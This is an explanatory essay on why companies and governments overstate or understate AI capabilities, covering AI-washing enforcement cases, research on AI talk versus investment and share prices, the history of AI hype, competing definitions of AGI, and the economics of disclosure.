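# Why companies and governments overstate or understate AI, and whether hype could delay general-purpose AI

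## What it means to overstate or understate AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things people use their minds for, such as proving theorems, holding a conversation or writing software. Companies sell AI and governments pay for it, and both often have reasons to describe it as either more or less capable than the evidence shows. An overstatement is a claim about an AI system that goes beyond the evidence the speaker had at the time. An understatement is a claim, or a silence, that leaves other people believing a system is less capable than the speaker has reason to think. Hype is a broader term for widely shared expectations of a technology that run ahead of the evidence, whoever started them.

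All three definitions judge a claim by the evidence available when it was made, whatever happens later. A company that announces a capability in January without evidence has overstated, even if the capability arrives in December. A sceptic who doubts the company in good faith and turns out to be wrong has made a mistake but has not understated. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) similarly counts as AI hype any claim without empirical or rigorous theoretical support. It requires a result to come from reproducible research, hold outside the original experiment and be described precisely, so a high mark on a multiple-choice test does not justify saying that a program understands language. Nearly all forecasts would fail this standard, since predictions about the future cannot be tested in advance. For forecasts, it seems fairer to ask whether the speaker's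 confidence matches the speaker's grounds.

### Four kinds of claim

It helps to sort claims about AI by the evidence that could support them.

- **What a system does now.** "It solves these puzzles." A fair test can settle this.
- **How it does it.** "It reasons", or "it works without human help." A score cannot settle this alone; someone has to look at the system's workings, or at the staff behind it.
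- **What it will do.** "It will replace accountants within five years." Trends and past forecasts bear on this, but only the date decides it.
- **What it means.** "It is a step towards human-level AI." The answer depends on a definition as well as on facts.

Overstatement and understatement usually start when a speaker uses good evidence for one kind of claim to support another kind. The launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 is an example. Astra had taken ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal. A model takes such a test through a "harness", the software that shows it the game and carries its notes from one move to the next. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) accurately reported in its opening lines that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard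 harness and 99.9% with an adapter made for OpenAI's models, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. The programmer Simon Willison also accurately reported the costs, about $26,000 for the lower score and $19,000 for the higher.

OpenAI put the 99.9% near the top of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The figure is true, but a reader who compares it with another company's score from the standard harness will overestimate the gap. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then made a broader claim, telling reporters that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Staff at the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, praised the result warmly. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not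 the model* reports that the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and that its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for the label was lacking.

A rival could understate the same result by quoting only the 62.7%. OpenAI had made a similar complaint in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with retained reasoning and a setting that condenses long histories. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but its complaint was reasonable. A common harness is the right basis for comparing models, while the adapter gives a better idea of what the model can do with its maker's tools.

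### A name from a funding proposal

The Oxford English Dictionary traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 funding proposal, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought support for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College, and the Rockefeller Foundation funded the project. The researchers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" in one summer on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement.

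Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term from its first use. On this account, McCarthy needed a name that would cover a mix of research problems, appeal to a funder and separate the group from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins*, also describes AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to win support. But Haigh adds that Edmund Berkeley had already told readers of *Giant Brains* in 1949 that computers were thinking machines. The founders of AI kept the word "thinking" for harder things, such as learning and using language, so in that respect the new brand was a more modest claim than Berkeley's.

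The term "artificial intelligence" later lost its appeal, and by the 2010s many researchers preferred to say "machine learning". In Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh attributes the older term's return to popular culture, because "large language model" (a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, the basis of today's chatbots) sounds technical, whereas everyone knows artificial intelligence from films. Bender also objects that one label makes many separate, purpose-built systems look like a single flexible learner. That objection is fair for a chess program and a protein-folding program, but weaker for the models of 2026. By July of that year, a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had both solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks, and beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

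### Simon's forecast, and AI in late 2026

In 1960 Herbert Simon, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, expected that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" (quoted in Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Communications of the ACM). He thought machines would match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. He expected that fewer people would then work as scientists and executives, and more as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers". Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) collects similar forecasts from Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky, two of the four people who proposed the workshop.

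Simon's main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program he had built with Allen Newell. It treated a proof as a path through a branching tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb to cut off unpromising branches. It worked surprisingly well on textbook theorems in logic. Simon and Newell took this as evidence about how minds work, and by 1957 they were announcing "machines that think, that learn, and that create", in a lecture that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) revisits. The forecast depended on their interpretation, because if thinking was this kind of search, machines could do more of it by searching more.

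Simon took a true claim about what a program did on a narrow set of tasks and extended it to everything an organisation does. The program's successor, the General Problem Solver, disappointed when its makers applied it beyond logic, partly because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with each added step. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step sequences and a hundred billion billion possible twenty-step sequences. Rules of thumb reduce the number to search, but rules that suit one kind of problem often fail on another. Researchers later showed that many central problems in planning, reasoning and learning belong to classes for which no known method stayed manageable as the problems grew.

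The lesson of 1960 does not apply directly to the present. The conjecture settled in July 2026 is one of several recent results. In September, Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of an ordinary computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the previous model. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed new models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at between 97% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Sceptics have also made wrong forecasts. Haigh argued in 2025 that language models were unlikely to produce new ideas because they build text one word at a time, but a year later they were settling open problems in mathematics. A claim that would have overstated AI in 2023 can be accurate now, so each claim needs to be checked against the evidence available when it was made.

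### What counts as AGI

Claims about AGI are harder to check because the people making them mean different things by the term. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts the definitions into five families, plus a position that rejects any threshold. It then uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess, under each of these views, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

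| What the definition counts | Example | Is the claim upheld? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on a broad set of cognitive tasks | Popular usage | Yes |
| Ability to do most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence on the replacement of workers |
| Position on a scale of skill and breadth | Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | No |
| A well-educated adult's profile across ten mental abilities | A psychometric proposal by 33 authors | No; long-term memory was very weak |
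| Efficiency in learning unfamiliar tasks | François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests | No |
| Nothing; the term carries too many value judgements | Critics of the concept | No verdict |

Aguilera Briones chose and graded the definitions alone, so another reader might well change a grade or two, but the split is hard to dispute. Some of the evidence has also become outdated quickly. The best competition entry of 2025 reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of Chollet's test, and in November 2026 ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. Competition entries and commercial models run under different conditions, so the two scores are only loosely comparable, but any "no" based on the low score should be reconsidered.

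Experts who know the systems well still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks it arrived with the first large language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, even if the models were not yet very good. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the term, has used Astra and finds that it speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark. The two could agree on every test score and still disagree about AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about dates: much of the apparent dispute over when AGI will come reflects different definitions. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". No test could support or refute a claim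 in that form.

### Hype and delay

The best-known model of hype is the "hype cycle" from Gartner, a consultancy. It is a curve of expectations over time, which shoot up after a new technology appears, collapse into disillusionment, and then settle at a steadier level. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects objections to the model. Scholars have called it a simplistic folk theory that can mislead people who plan by it. The curve doesn't explain why expectations rose, how long the slump will last, or which technologies will never recover. Belsunces Gonçalves also doubts that it fits AGI, whose promoters practise what he calls "deep hype", making promises so large and so distant that nobody can check them in the present. Disappointment therefore need not follow.

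Hype delays AGI if AGI arrives later than it would have if claims about AI had been accurate and the science had been the same, with AGI defined the same way in both cases. If AGI arrives in 2035 but would otherwise have arrived in 2032, hype delayed it by three years. If it would otherwise have arrived in 2045, hype brought it forward by ten years. "The same science" means that the problems are equally hard and researchers start from the same knowledge. Money, people and choices of direction can differ, since hype can only act through them. A missed deadline therefore does not prove that hype delayed AGI. The machines Simon predicted had not appeared by 1985, but sober forecasts would not have made the search trees any smaller. Nobody can observe the world without hype, so any judgment about whether hype delayed AGI has to rest on indirect evidence about where money and effort went and where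 they would have gone instead.

People who think hype delays AGI give three reasons. First, imitation systems, which are products that fake a capability with scripts, narrow rules or hidden workers, may take the place of real advances. Second, broken promises may lead to an "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest fall sharply. Third, excitement about one approach may draw money and people away from others; Thais lists this narrowing of research among the harms of hype. The opposing argument is that hype brings AGI sooner, because inflated expectations attract funding for computers, researchers and experiments that accurate expectations would not. The early history of AI gives this some support. AI had little to sell in its first decades, and Haigh argues that its health as a field depended on persuading wealthy sponsors that spectacular success was close.

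## What companies and governments gain from overstating AI

Exaggerating what an AI system can do costs almost nothing, and it may bring in investors, customers or a bigger budget. Someone weighing up such a claim on self-interest alone could use a simple rule. Exaggeration pays when:

*chance that people believe it × gain > chance of exposure × penalty*

The penalty includes all the losses from being caught, such as fines, legal fees and lost customers. Many people stay honest even when they would gain more by lying, so the rule only shows where the temptation to lie is strongest. The temptation is strong in AI because outsiders rarely see the code, data or staff behind a product. They depend on what the seller tells them, so they are more likely to believe a false claim and the seller is less likely to be caught.

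### The rule with real penalties

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first cases over AI washing. The term refers to marketing that exaggerates how much AI a firm uses or what that AI does. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, had told the public that it "put[s] collective data to work to make our artificial intelligence smarter". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the AI it described. Global Predictions, an adviser in San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

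The SEC gave no figure for what the claims earned, but the rule can be used to estimate how large a gain would have made them worthwhile. If Delphia had an even chance of convincing clients and a one-in-ten chance of exposure, its expected penalty was $22,500, so any gain above $45,000 would have been enough. For Global Predictions, the threshold would have been $35,000. An adviser that charges 1% a year earns $45,000 on $4.5 million of clients' money, which is very little for an investment firm. Even if exposure had been certain, a gain above $450,000 would have made Delphia's claim worthwhile.

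A fine is rarely the whole cost. If exposure also cost Delphia $2 million in lost business and legal fees, the threshold at one-in-ten odds would rise to $445,000. The result depends mostly on the odds of exposure and the damage to reputation, and outsiders can only guess at both. The incentive to overstate also depends on who collects the gain. A founder may sell shares or receive a bonus within months, while the company pays the fine years later.

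Companies risk less by exaggerating forecasts than by exaggerating what a current product does. If an investment adviser says "Our AI chooses the investments," an investigator can check the claim by examining the system. There is no such check for "Our AI will beat every fund manager by 2030," and by then the speaker may have left the firm or may blame the delay on regulators or a chip shortage. US law also gives forecasts more protection. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields listed companies from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if the statements come with meaningful warnings or the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew they were false. This protection does not cover false statements of present fact or apply to cases brought by the SEC.

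Companies also seem to adjust their claims to the setting. According to *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), sophisticated firms write cautiously about AI in legally binding annual reports and make much larger claims in slides, investor-day videos and social media. Most monitoring tools analyze only text, so they are less likely to catch a boast in a picture.

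### Investment and cheaper loans

Older evidence suggests that the AI label helped start-ups raise money. In 2019 MMC Ventures, a London investment firm, examined 2,830 European companies regarded as AI start-ups and found no evidence of AI in 40% of them, according to TechHQ's *AI will attract investors, but only substance pays* (2019). MMC also found that the median funding round was about 15% larger for start-ups calling themselves AI businesses than for other software start-ups, according to Growth Business.

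The two figures together do not show that a false label was worth 15%, because the median includes start-ups with real AI, which may have deserved the extra money. MMC's David Kelnar also spoke of companies that people "assume" are AI companies, so some of the 40% may never have claimed to be. The 40% figure also depends partly on what counts as AI, which people already disagreed about in 2019.

Any funding premium for AI start-ups may since have disappeared. Sudarmaji (2026) compared start-ups across 15 industries and found average funding of $115.18 million for AI start-ups and $117.98 million for the rest. The number of employees predicted funding much better than the AI label did. Sudarmaji's explanation is that AI has become ordinary infrastructure, so the label no longer makes a company stand out. That is plausible, but with averages above $100 million, the sample probably consists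 of well-established companies, and the finding may not apply to founders who don't yet have a product.

Using AI is different from claiming to use it. In *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools?*, Impink and Wright matched software start-ups that used generative AI to develop products with similar ones that didn't. The users raised 15% less funding, especially where many similar competitors had adopted the same tools. But those that aimed at broad markets and adopted generative AI within six months of its release raised 30% more. So even a true claim to use AI may not help a company raise more money once its rivals can make the same claim.

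Overstating AI has also helped companies borrow more cheaply, at least in China. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, studied listed Chinese companies from 2015 to 2024. They estimated how much each company would write about AI given its AI patents, and treated any excess as a sign of AI washing. Before 2021, companies with a large excess borrowed more cheaply than others. That year, China's 14th Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority, which gave lenders more reason to check companies' AI claims. The borrowing costs of the AI-washing companies then rose by at least 12.5 basis points (0.125 percentage points) relative to the others, or 1.25 million yuan a year on a billion yuan of debt.

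Patents are an imperfect measure of ability, since a company may keep its methods secret or make good use of AI that it buys from someone else. But Xu and colleagues found that the companies with the most excess talk were also more likely to break regulations later. This sign of dishonesty in other areas makes it harder to dismiss the gap between talk and patents as a difference in patenting habits.

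### Share prices

The number of sentences about AI in companies' quarterly earnings calls, where executives speak to shareholders, rose more than fivefold after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *AI Hype or Reality?* (Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues, 2025).

The most useful evidence on what companies gain from this talk comes from *AI Washing* (Li, 2025), which compares what 721 US companies said about AI with whom they employed. Li left out technology firms to study companies that use AI in some other business. To measure "AI talk", Li used a language model to find passages in which managers described AI work in their own companies. "AI walk" is the share of a company's jobs that involve AI, which Li took from employees' online résumés.

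Companies that talk more about AI do employ more AI staff, but mainly because large, rich companies do both. When Li compared each company with itself over time, more talk was followed by more hiring before 2019 but not afterwards. A later summary by Li, also titled *AI Washing*, counts 246 cases between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company announced plans for AI and hired nobody for AI work in the next two years.

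Investors initially rewarded companies for talking about AI. In Li's later figures, a company whose AI talk was one standard deviation higher gained an extra 0.2% in the three days around its earnings call, or $10 million for a company worth $5 billion. Having more AI staff brought no immediate gain. Over the following year, however, companies that talked heavily about AI ended 1.9% down, while those with more AI staff gained 9.3% per standard deviation.

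The reward was about seven times as large when the call came within a week of the company selling new shares. At that rate, a company raising $500 million would get about $7 million more for the same shares, and it would keep that money when the share price later fell. Talk about AI rose sharply before such sales, but AI staffing did not. Chief executives' pay seems to matter too. After ChatGPT appeared, companies whose chief executives stood to gain most from a rising share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than those whose chief executives stood to gain least. Their hiring showed no clear increase.

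These figures separate talk from investment fairly well, but they do not measure whether the AI works. Li found that AI staff predict later AI patents while talk does not, so the hiring measure does reflect some real AI work. But the data end in mid-2024, and a company can now hand long software tasks to AI agents without employing many specialists. The long-run fall is less certain than the short-run gain. The 2025 version counted talk about current AI work instead of future plans. In that version, talk was associated with somewhat higher returns even a year later, and investors marked down only the companies that hired nobody.

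Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found a similar pattern in about 2,300 Chinese companies. They scored each company by combining the number of AI terms in its reports with a vision model's rating of how exaggerated its investor slides were. A one-standard-deviation rise in this score was associated with an extra return of about 1.25% around the earnings announcement. Among companies that then failed to invest, the same rise was associated with returns roughly seven percentage points lower over 180 days. Short-term funds bought shares in high-scoring companies, while long-term institutions sold them.

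In their Chinese study, Wen and Guo labelled 12.4% of observations as AI washing. The label went to any company in the top 30% of its industry for talk about AI and the bottom half for later AI investment. If talk and investment were unrelated, those cut-offs would catch about 15%, so the 12.4% reflects where Wen and Guo set the cut-offs and is a poor guide to how common deception is. The label also uses investment from the four quarters after the talk, which overlap with the 180 days of poor returns, so some companies may have been labelled because they had a bad year and cut their AI budgets. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, using another measure, likewise found that investors overvalue AI-washing companies for about three quarters.

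Allbirds, a struggling maker of wool shoes, gained far more than any of these averages. In April 2026 it announced that it would move into AI, and its market value rose from $21 million to $148 million in a day. Dhanorkar, a scholar of corporate sustainability, calls the announcement vague and the episode AI washing. By June the company had renamed itself Smartbird and secured $100 million in financing, but it had no customers or data centres (Constantin, 2026, *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*). A regulator would find it hard to call the announcement false, because Allbirds was stating an intention.

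Companies can also please investors, and limit the damage to their share price, by attributing job cuts to AI rather than financial trouble. In a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by the website Resume.org, 59% said they stress AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because "it plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble does, according to The Daily Upside. The survey covers only what managers were willing to admit, and some may have been responding to both AI and financial trouble. The research firm Forrester estimated that AI and automation accounted for fewer than 100,000 lost jobs in 2025.

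### Customers, recruits and influence over policy

Customers are the easiest group to win by overstating AI, but they are also the quickest to discover that the claims were wrong. The clearest figures come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law. In August 2025 the FTC (2025) sued Air AI, which sold AI tools to small businesses and entrepreneurs with promises of growth, high earnings and guaranteed refunds. The agency alleged that some customers lost as much as $250,000. These losses fell on people who believed the claims, but nobody has measured how many would have bought from Air AI if it had described the product accurately.

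There is less evidence about recruits. An engineer might accept lower pay at a company that seems close to general-purpose AI, especially when part of the pay is shares. But in Li's comparison, the companies that talked more about AI did not go on to employ more AI specialists, though most of them may not have been trying to. Recruits also learn within weeks of starting whether claims about the company's current AI are true, so exaggerating those claims to them is risky. A distant goal such as AGI suits recruitment better, because an employee can believe in it for years without seeing it arrive.

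Influence over policy can be worth more to a company than any single sale, because a subsidy or favourable rule benefits it for years. Xu and colleagues found that Chinese companies that talked about AI more than their patents warranted were more likely to receive government innovation subsidies. Officials, like lenders, can read an annual report more easily than they can test an algorithm. In the United States, OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the AI race with China would effectively be over if American developers could not train on copyrighted material under fair use. OpenAI may have believed this forecast, but no one could test it before officials had to decide, and the company stood to save a great deal in licence fees and legal costs if they accepted it.

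### Enforcement up to 2026

US regulators mostly apply old laws against deception. The FTC's stated policy, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), is to act when a company deceives consumers about what its AI products can do "or the sales they will generate". Between April 2025 and February 2026, the agency brought three cases over deceptive AI marketing, including the one against Air AI. In the other two, it accused Growth Cave of misrepresenting its "AI software" and Workado of overstating the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said a test on general text found 53%. A regulator can easily win a case like Workado's because one experiment decides it.

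| Case | Claim at issue | Payment | Known scale of gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Client data trained its investment AI | $225,000 | Not published |
| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | First regulated AI financial adviser | $175,000 | Not published |
| Air AI (FTC, sued 2025) | Growth, earnings and refunds from AI tools | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment | Up to $250,000 for one customer |
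| Cox Media Group and two other firms (FTC, 2026) | "Active Listening" AI marketing service | $930,000 in total | Not published |
| Crypto trading platform (SEC, sued 2026) | AI trading signals | Undecided when the SEC sued | $12.5 million from over 300 investors |

When the penalty for overstating AI can be compared with the gain, it looks small. Air AI's settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay. They owe $50,000, a fifth of what a single customer could have lost. A large fine therefore does little to deter a seller who expects to spend the money before the regulator acts. The settlement also bans the company and its operators from selling business opportunities, which may hurt them more than the payment.

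The crypto platform shows the limits of fines even more plainly. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports the SEC's allegations that two shell entities impersonated real financial advisers, used WhatsApp groups and non-existent AI trading signals to draw investors onto a fake trading platform, and took their money. The alleged scheme is ordinary fraud that used AI as bait. The people behind a shell company can abandon it, so they are unlikely to be exposed or to pay much of any penalty. For founders who use their own names, prosecution is the greater threat. In June 2024 the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a hiring start-up, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million, and in 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app with hidden human workers.

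A White House plan directed the FTC to review older investigations for legal theories that burden AI innovation, and in late 2025 the agency set aside an order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool. A lawyer quoted by CFO Dive reads this as leniency towards products with legitimate uses, and "not a free pass for false or deceptive claims". The orders that the FTC (2026) finalised in August against Cox Media Group and two other firms support that reading.

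SEC enforcement of all kinds declined. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 348 actions in the fiscal year to September 2026 and about $1.1 billion in monetary relief. Those totals cover all violations, so they do not show whether the SEC has become more lenient about AI claims. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reports that David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director since May, said in October that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. Investors were by then worried about a bubble, and Woodcock wanted companies to disclose the risks fully.

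Such enforcement would miss most of the gains in Li's data. A manager who speaks optimistically about AI plans, adds the usual warnings and then hires nobody has probably broken no law. In China, too, Xu and colleagues found no sign that regulatory action explained the rise in borrowing costs. Lenders seem to have started checking companies' AI claims themselves once AI mattered enough to make this worthwhile.

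### Researchers' incentives

Scientists also have reasons to overstate their work, because they compete for grants, citations and press coverage. The founders of AI promised a funder a significant advance in one summer, and applicants today still have to persuade reviewers who read dozens of other proposals. Peng and colleagues (2024) examined tens of thousands of applications to two US agencies and a Danish foundation, and found that those with many promotional words were up to twice as likely to be funded. The same proposals also tended to be more innovative and to have more influence later, so the promotional words may have been partly accurate.

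Researchers can overstate a result and still be widely cited. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) looked at well-known findings in psychology, economics and general science that other teams had tried to replicate. Papers whose findings failed to replicate had more citations than papers whose findings held up, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations mentioned the failure. Surprising results attract readers and are also more likely to be wrong.

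Press coverage seems to be a weaker reward for overstating AI. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the health papers they described. Forty per cent of the releases gave more direct advice than the paper did, and news stories usually repeated the exaggeration. Yet the exaggerated releases were hardly more likely to produce news stories than the others. If that holds for AI, a university press office that exaggerates risks its reputation for little extra coverage.

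None of these three studies is about AI, and AI research differs in ways that both discourage and encourage exaggeration. Anyone can download a public model and test it within days, which can expose exaggerated claims faster than in medicine. But many of the strongest results come from private systems that outsiders cannot examine. AI researchers also move between universities and companies, where a reputation for breakthroughs can be worth far more than a grant.

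### What governments gain

Government agencies compete for money, as start-ups do, and a foreign rival is one of the best arguments for a larger budget. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project helped the US Defense Department justify its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that China could overtake the United States, and recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The commission may well have been right about China, but an agency that wants money gains from a high estimate of its rival. Outsiders cannot check an estimate that rests on secret intelligence, and if the rival later falls short of it, officials can say that the spending worked.

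Governments can gain prestige from overstating AI with even less evidence. In October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Sophia could move its face expressively and hold simple conversations, often using scripts, but citizenship suggested it was closer to a person. The announcement drew worldwide coverage in the same week that the kingdom presented Neom, its planned $500 billion city, to foreign investors. Journalists pointed out that Sophia appeared without the headscarf and male guardian that Saudi rules required of women.

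Hanson Robotics gained publicity too. Its chief scientist, Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the term AGI, told The Verge that few people would follow an explanation of Sophia's logic engine, but that a smiling robot face made them feel AGI might be near. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, said Sophia was to AI what conjuring is to real magic. The criticism did Saudi Arabia little harm, because an honorary gesture, unlike a product, has no deadline or performance target to miss.

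In January 2025 the British government published an estimate that fully digitising public services could produce more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains, or 4% to 7% of public-sector spending. The estimate covers digital technology in general, but ministers used it when they promised to reform the state with AI. The figure helped them promise better services without higher taxes.

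In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, reported on departments' readiness to use AI. An estimated 28% of central government's systems were outdated in 2024, and 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems still had no funding for repairs. The committee did not recalculate the potential saving of £45 billion, and such estimates are hard to disprove. But AI needs accessible, readable data, and the committee found that much government data was of poor quality and locked in old systems. The savings therefore depended on repairs that the government had not yet fully funded.

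Saving time also does not automatically save money. In June 2025 the British government announced that civil servants in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant had saved 26 minutes a day, based on the users' own estimates. In August the Department for Business and Trade published an evaluation of its own trial, which found that users were mostly satisfied and some tasks went faster, but found no robust evidence of higher productivity. A person who writes an email more quickly may spend the spare minutes on something useful, or may need them to check the email. To save public money, a department must handle more cases with the same staff or the same number of cases with fewer staff, and a survey of minutes saved cannot show whether this has happened. AI agents have improved a great deal since those trials, so a new trial might well have a better result, but it would still need to count the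 cases handled.

A government can also exaggerate to frighten an enemy. A weapon that doesn't work yet may still deter a rival who believes it does. The best-documented example comes from missile defence. In tests that led up to a successful interception in 1984, US officials planned to set off an explosion near the target if the interceptor narrowly missed, so that Soviet observers would record a hit. The interceptor missed by too much for the plan to work. Congress's General Accounting Office confirmed the plan ten years later and concluded that deception had not affected the successful test. Military secrecy is legal and expected, so exposing a deception may take a decade. Claims about military AI would be just as hard to check.

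### Honest belief, good forecasts and repeat customers

Many people who exaggerate are not calculating liars, though the payoff rule can make them sound that way. Executives spend their days with colleagues who share their hopes, and they often put their own money into the company, so they can overstate its AI without meaning to deceive anyone. Incentives can also favour exaggeration without anyone calculating the benefit. If investors prefer confident founders, the most confident founders get the money, and the public hears mainly from people who believe more than the evidence supports. However, honest belief is a better defence for a forecast than for a claim about a current product, because a company such as Delphia is in a position to know whether its AI exists.

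Some bold forecasts by people with a financial interest in AI have also come true. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". He had a company to finance, which gave him a motive to make such a forecast. But it looks accurate, since an OpenAI model settled the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026. A forecaster's self-interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false. One accurate forecast also doesn't make the next one reliable, because an industry that makes hundreds of predictions will have some correct ones to quote.

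Repeat customers are probably the strongest check on exaggeration. A company that sells a coding assistant by the month loses money soon after the product disappoints, and programmers warn each other about bad tools. Air AI's customers, by contrast, could lose a quarter of a million dollars before they discovered the problem. In terms of the rule, a company that depends on renewals is almost certain to be exposed, and the penalty grows with every customer who leaves, so it has good reason to describe this year's product fairly accurately. Dependence on renewals does much less to restrain forecasts, because even a customer satisfied with the current model has no way of knowing whether the company is right about AGI.

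## What companies and governments gain from understating AI

Investors and customers mostly reward companies that make AI look strong, so a company with a good system usually has reason to show it off. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that keeping quiet about a good product does not pay. They assumed that sellers can stay silent but cannot lie, perhaps because an outside tester certifies the results, and that buyers know the sellers have results to show.

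Suppose four companies have AI systems worth 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a buyer, and each company knows the value of its own. If all four keep quiet, buyers can't tell the systems apart and will pay the average, 50. The companies with systems worth 80 and 60 then gain by publishing their results. Buyers realise that the two silent companies have the weaker systems and will pay only 30 for either, so the company whose system is worth 40 publishes too. Buyers can then infer that the last silent company has the system worth 20. Economists call this process unraveling.

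*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower lifetime cost. A buyer who knows that sellers choose what to disclose will wonder about the charts the salesman didn't bring. Similarly, if a company runs thirty tests and publishes only three benchmark scores, an informed reader will wonder about the other results.

Unraveling can stop early if publishing has a cost. The table shows what each of the four companies ends up with under three assumptions, if all of them start out silent.

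| Value of the system | Publishing is free | Publishing costs anyone 25 | Publishing costs only the best company 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 55 | 47 (silent) |
| 60 | 60 | 40 (silent) | 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 (silent) | 47 (silent) |
| 20 | 20 (silent) | 20 + 20 = 40 (silent) | 47 (silent) |

In the middle case, rivals might learn something worth 25 from any published result. The best company still publishes and keeps 55. Buyers then pay 40 for a system without published results, which is the average value of the other three. The company whose system is worth 60 would keep only 35 if it published, so it doesn't, and buyers undervalue its system by a third. In the last case, the best company would have to spend 45 on safeguards once anyone knew how strong its system was. It does better by not publishing, and buyers pay the same for its system as for the two weakest.

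Buyers also need to know that a company has results to hide, because a company that never ran a test and one that disliked the result both publish nothing.

### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI made the clearest admission that disclosure helps rivals in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published a score that OpenAI had tracked privately since at least 2019, and wrote that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". The score, perplexity, measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of unfamiliar text after pretraining, its first big stage of training, and lower is better. The logarithm of OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If those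 are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which is equivalent to choosing among that many equally likely fragments.

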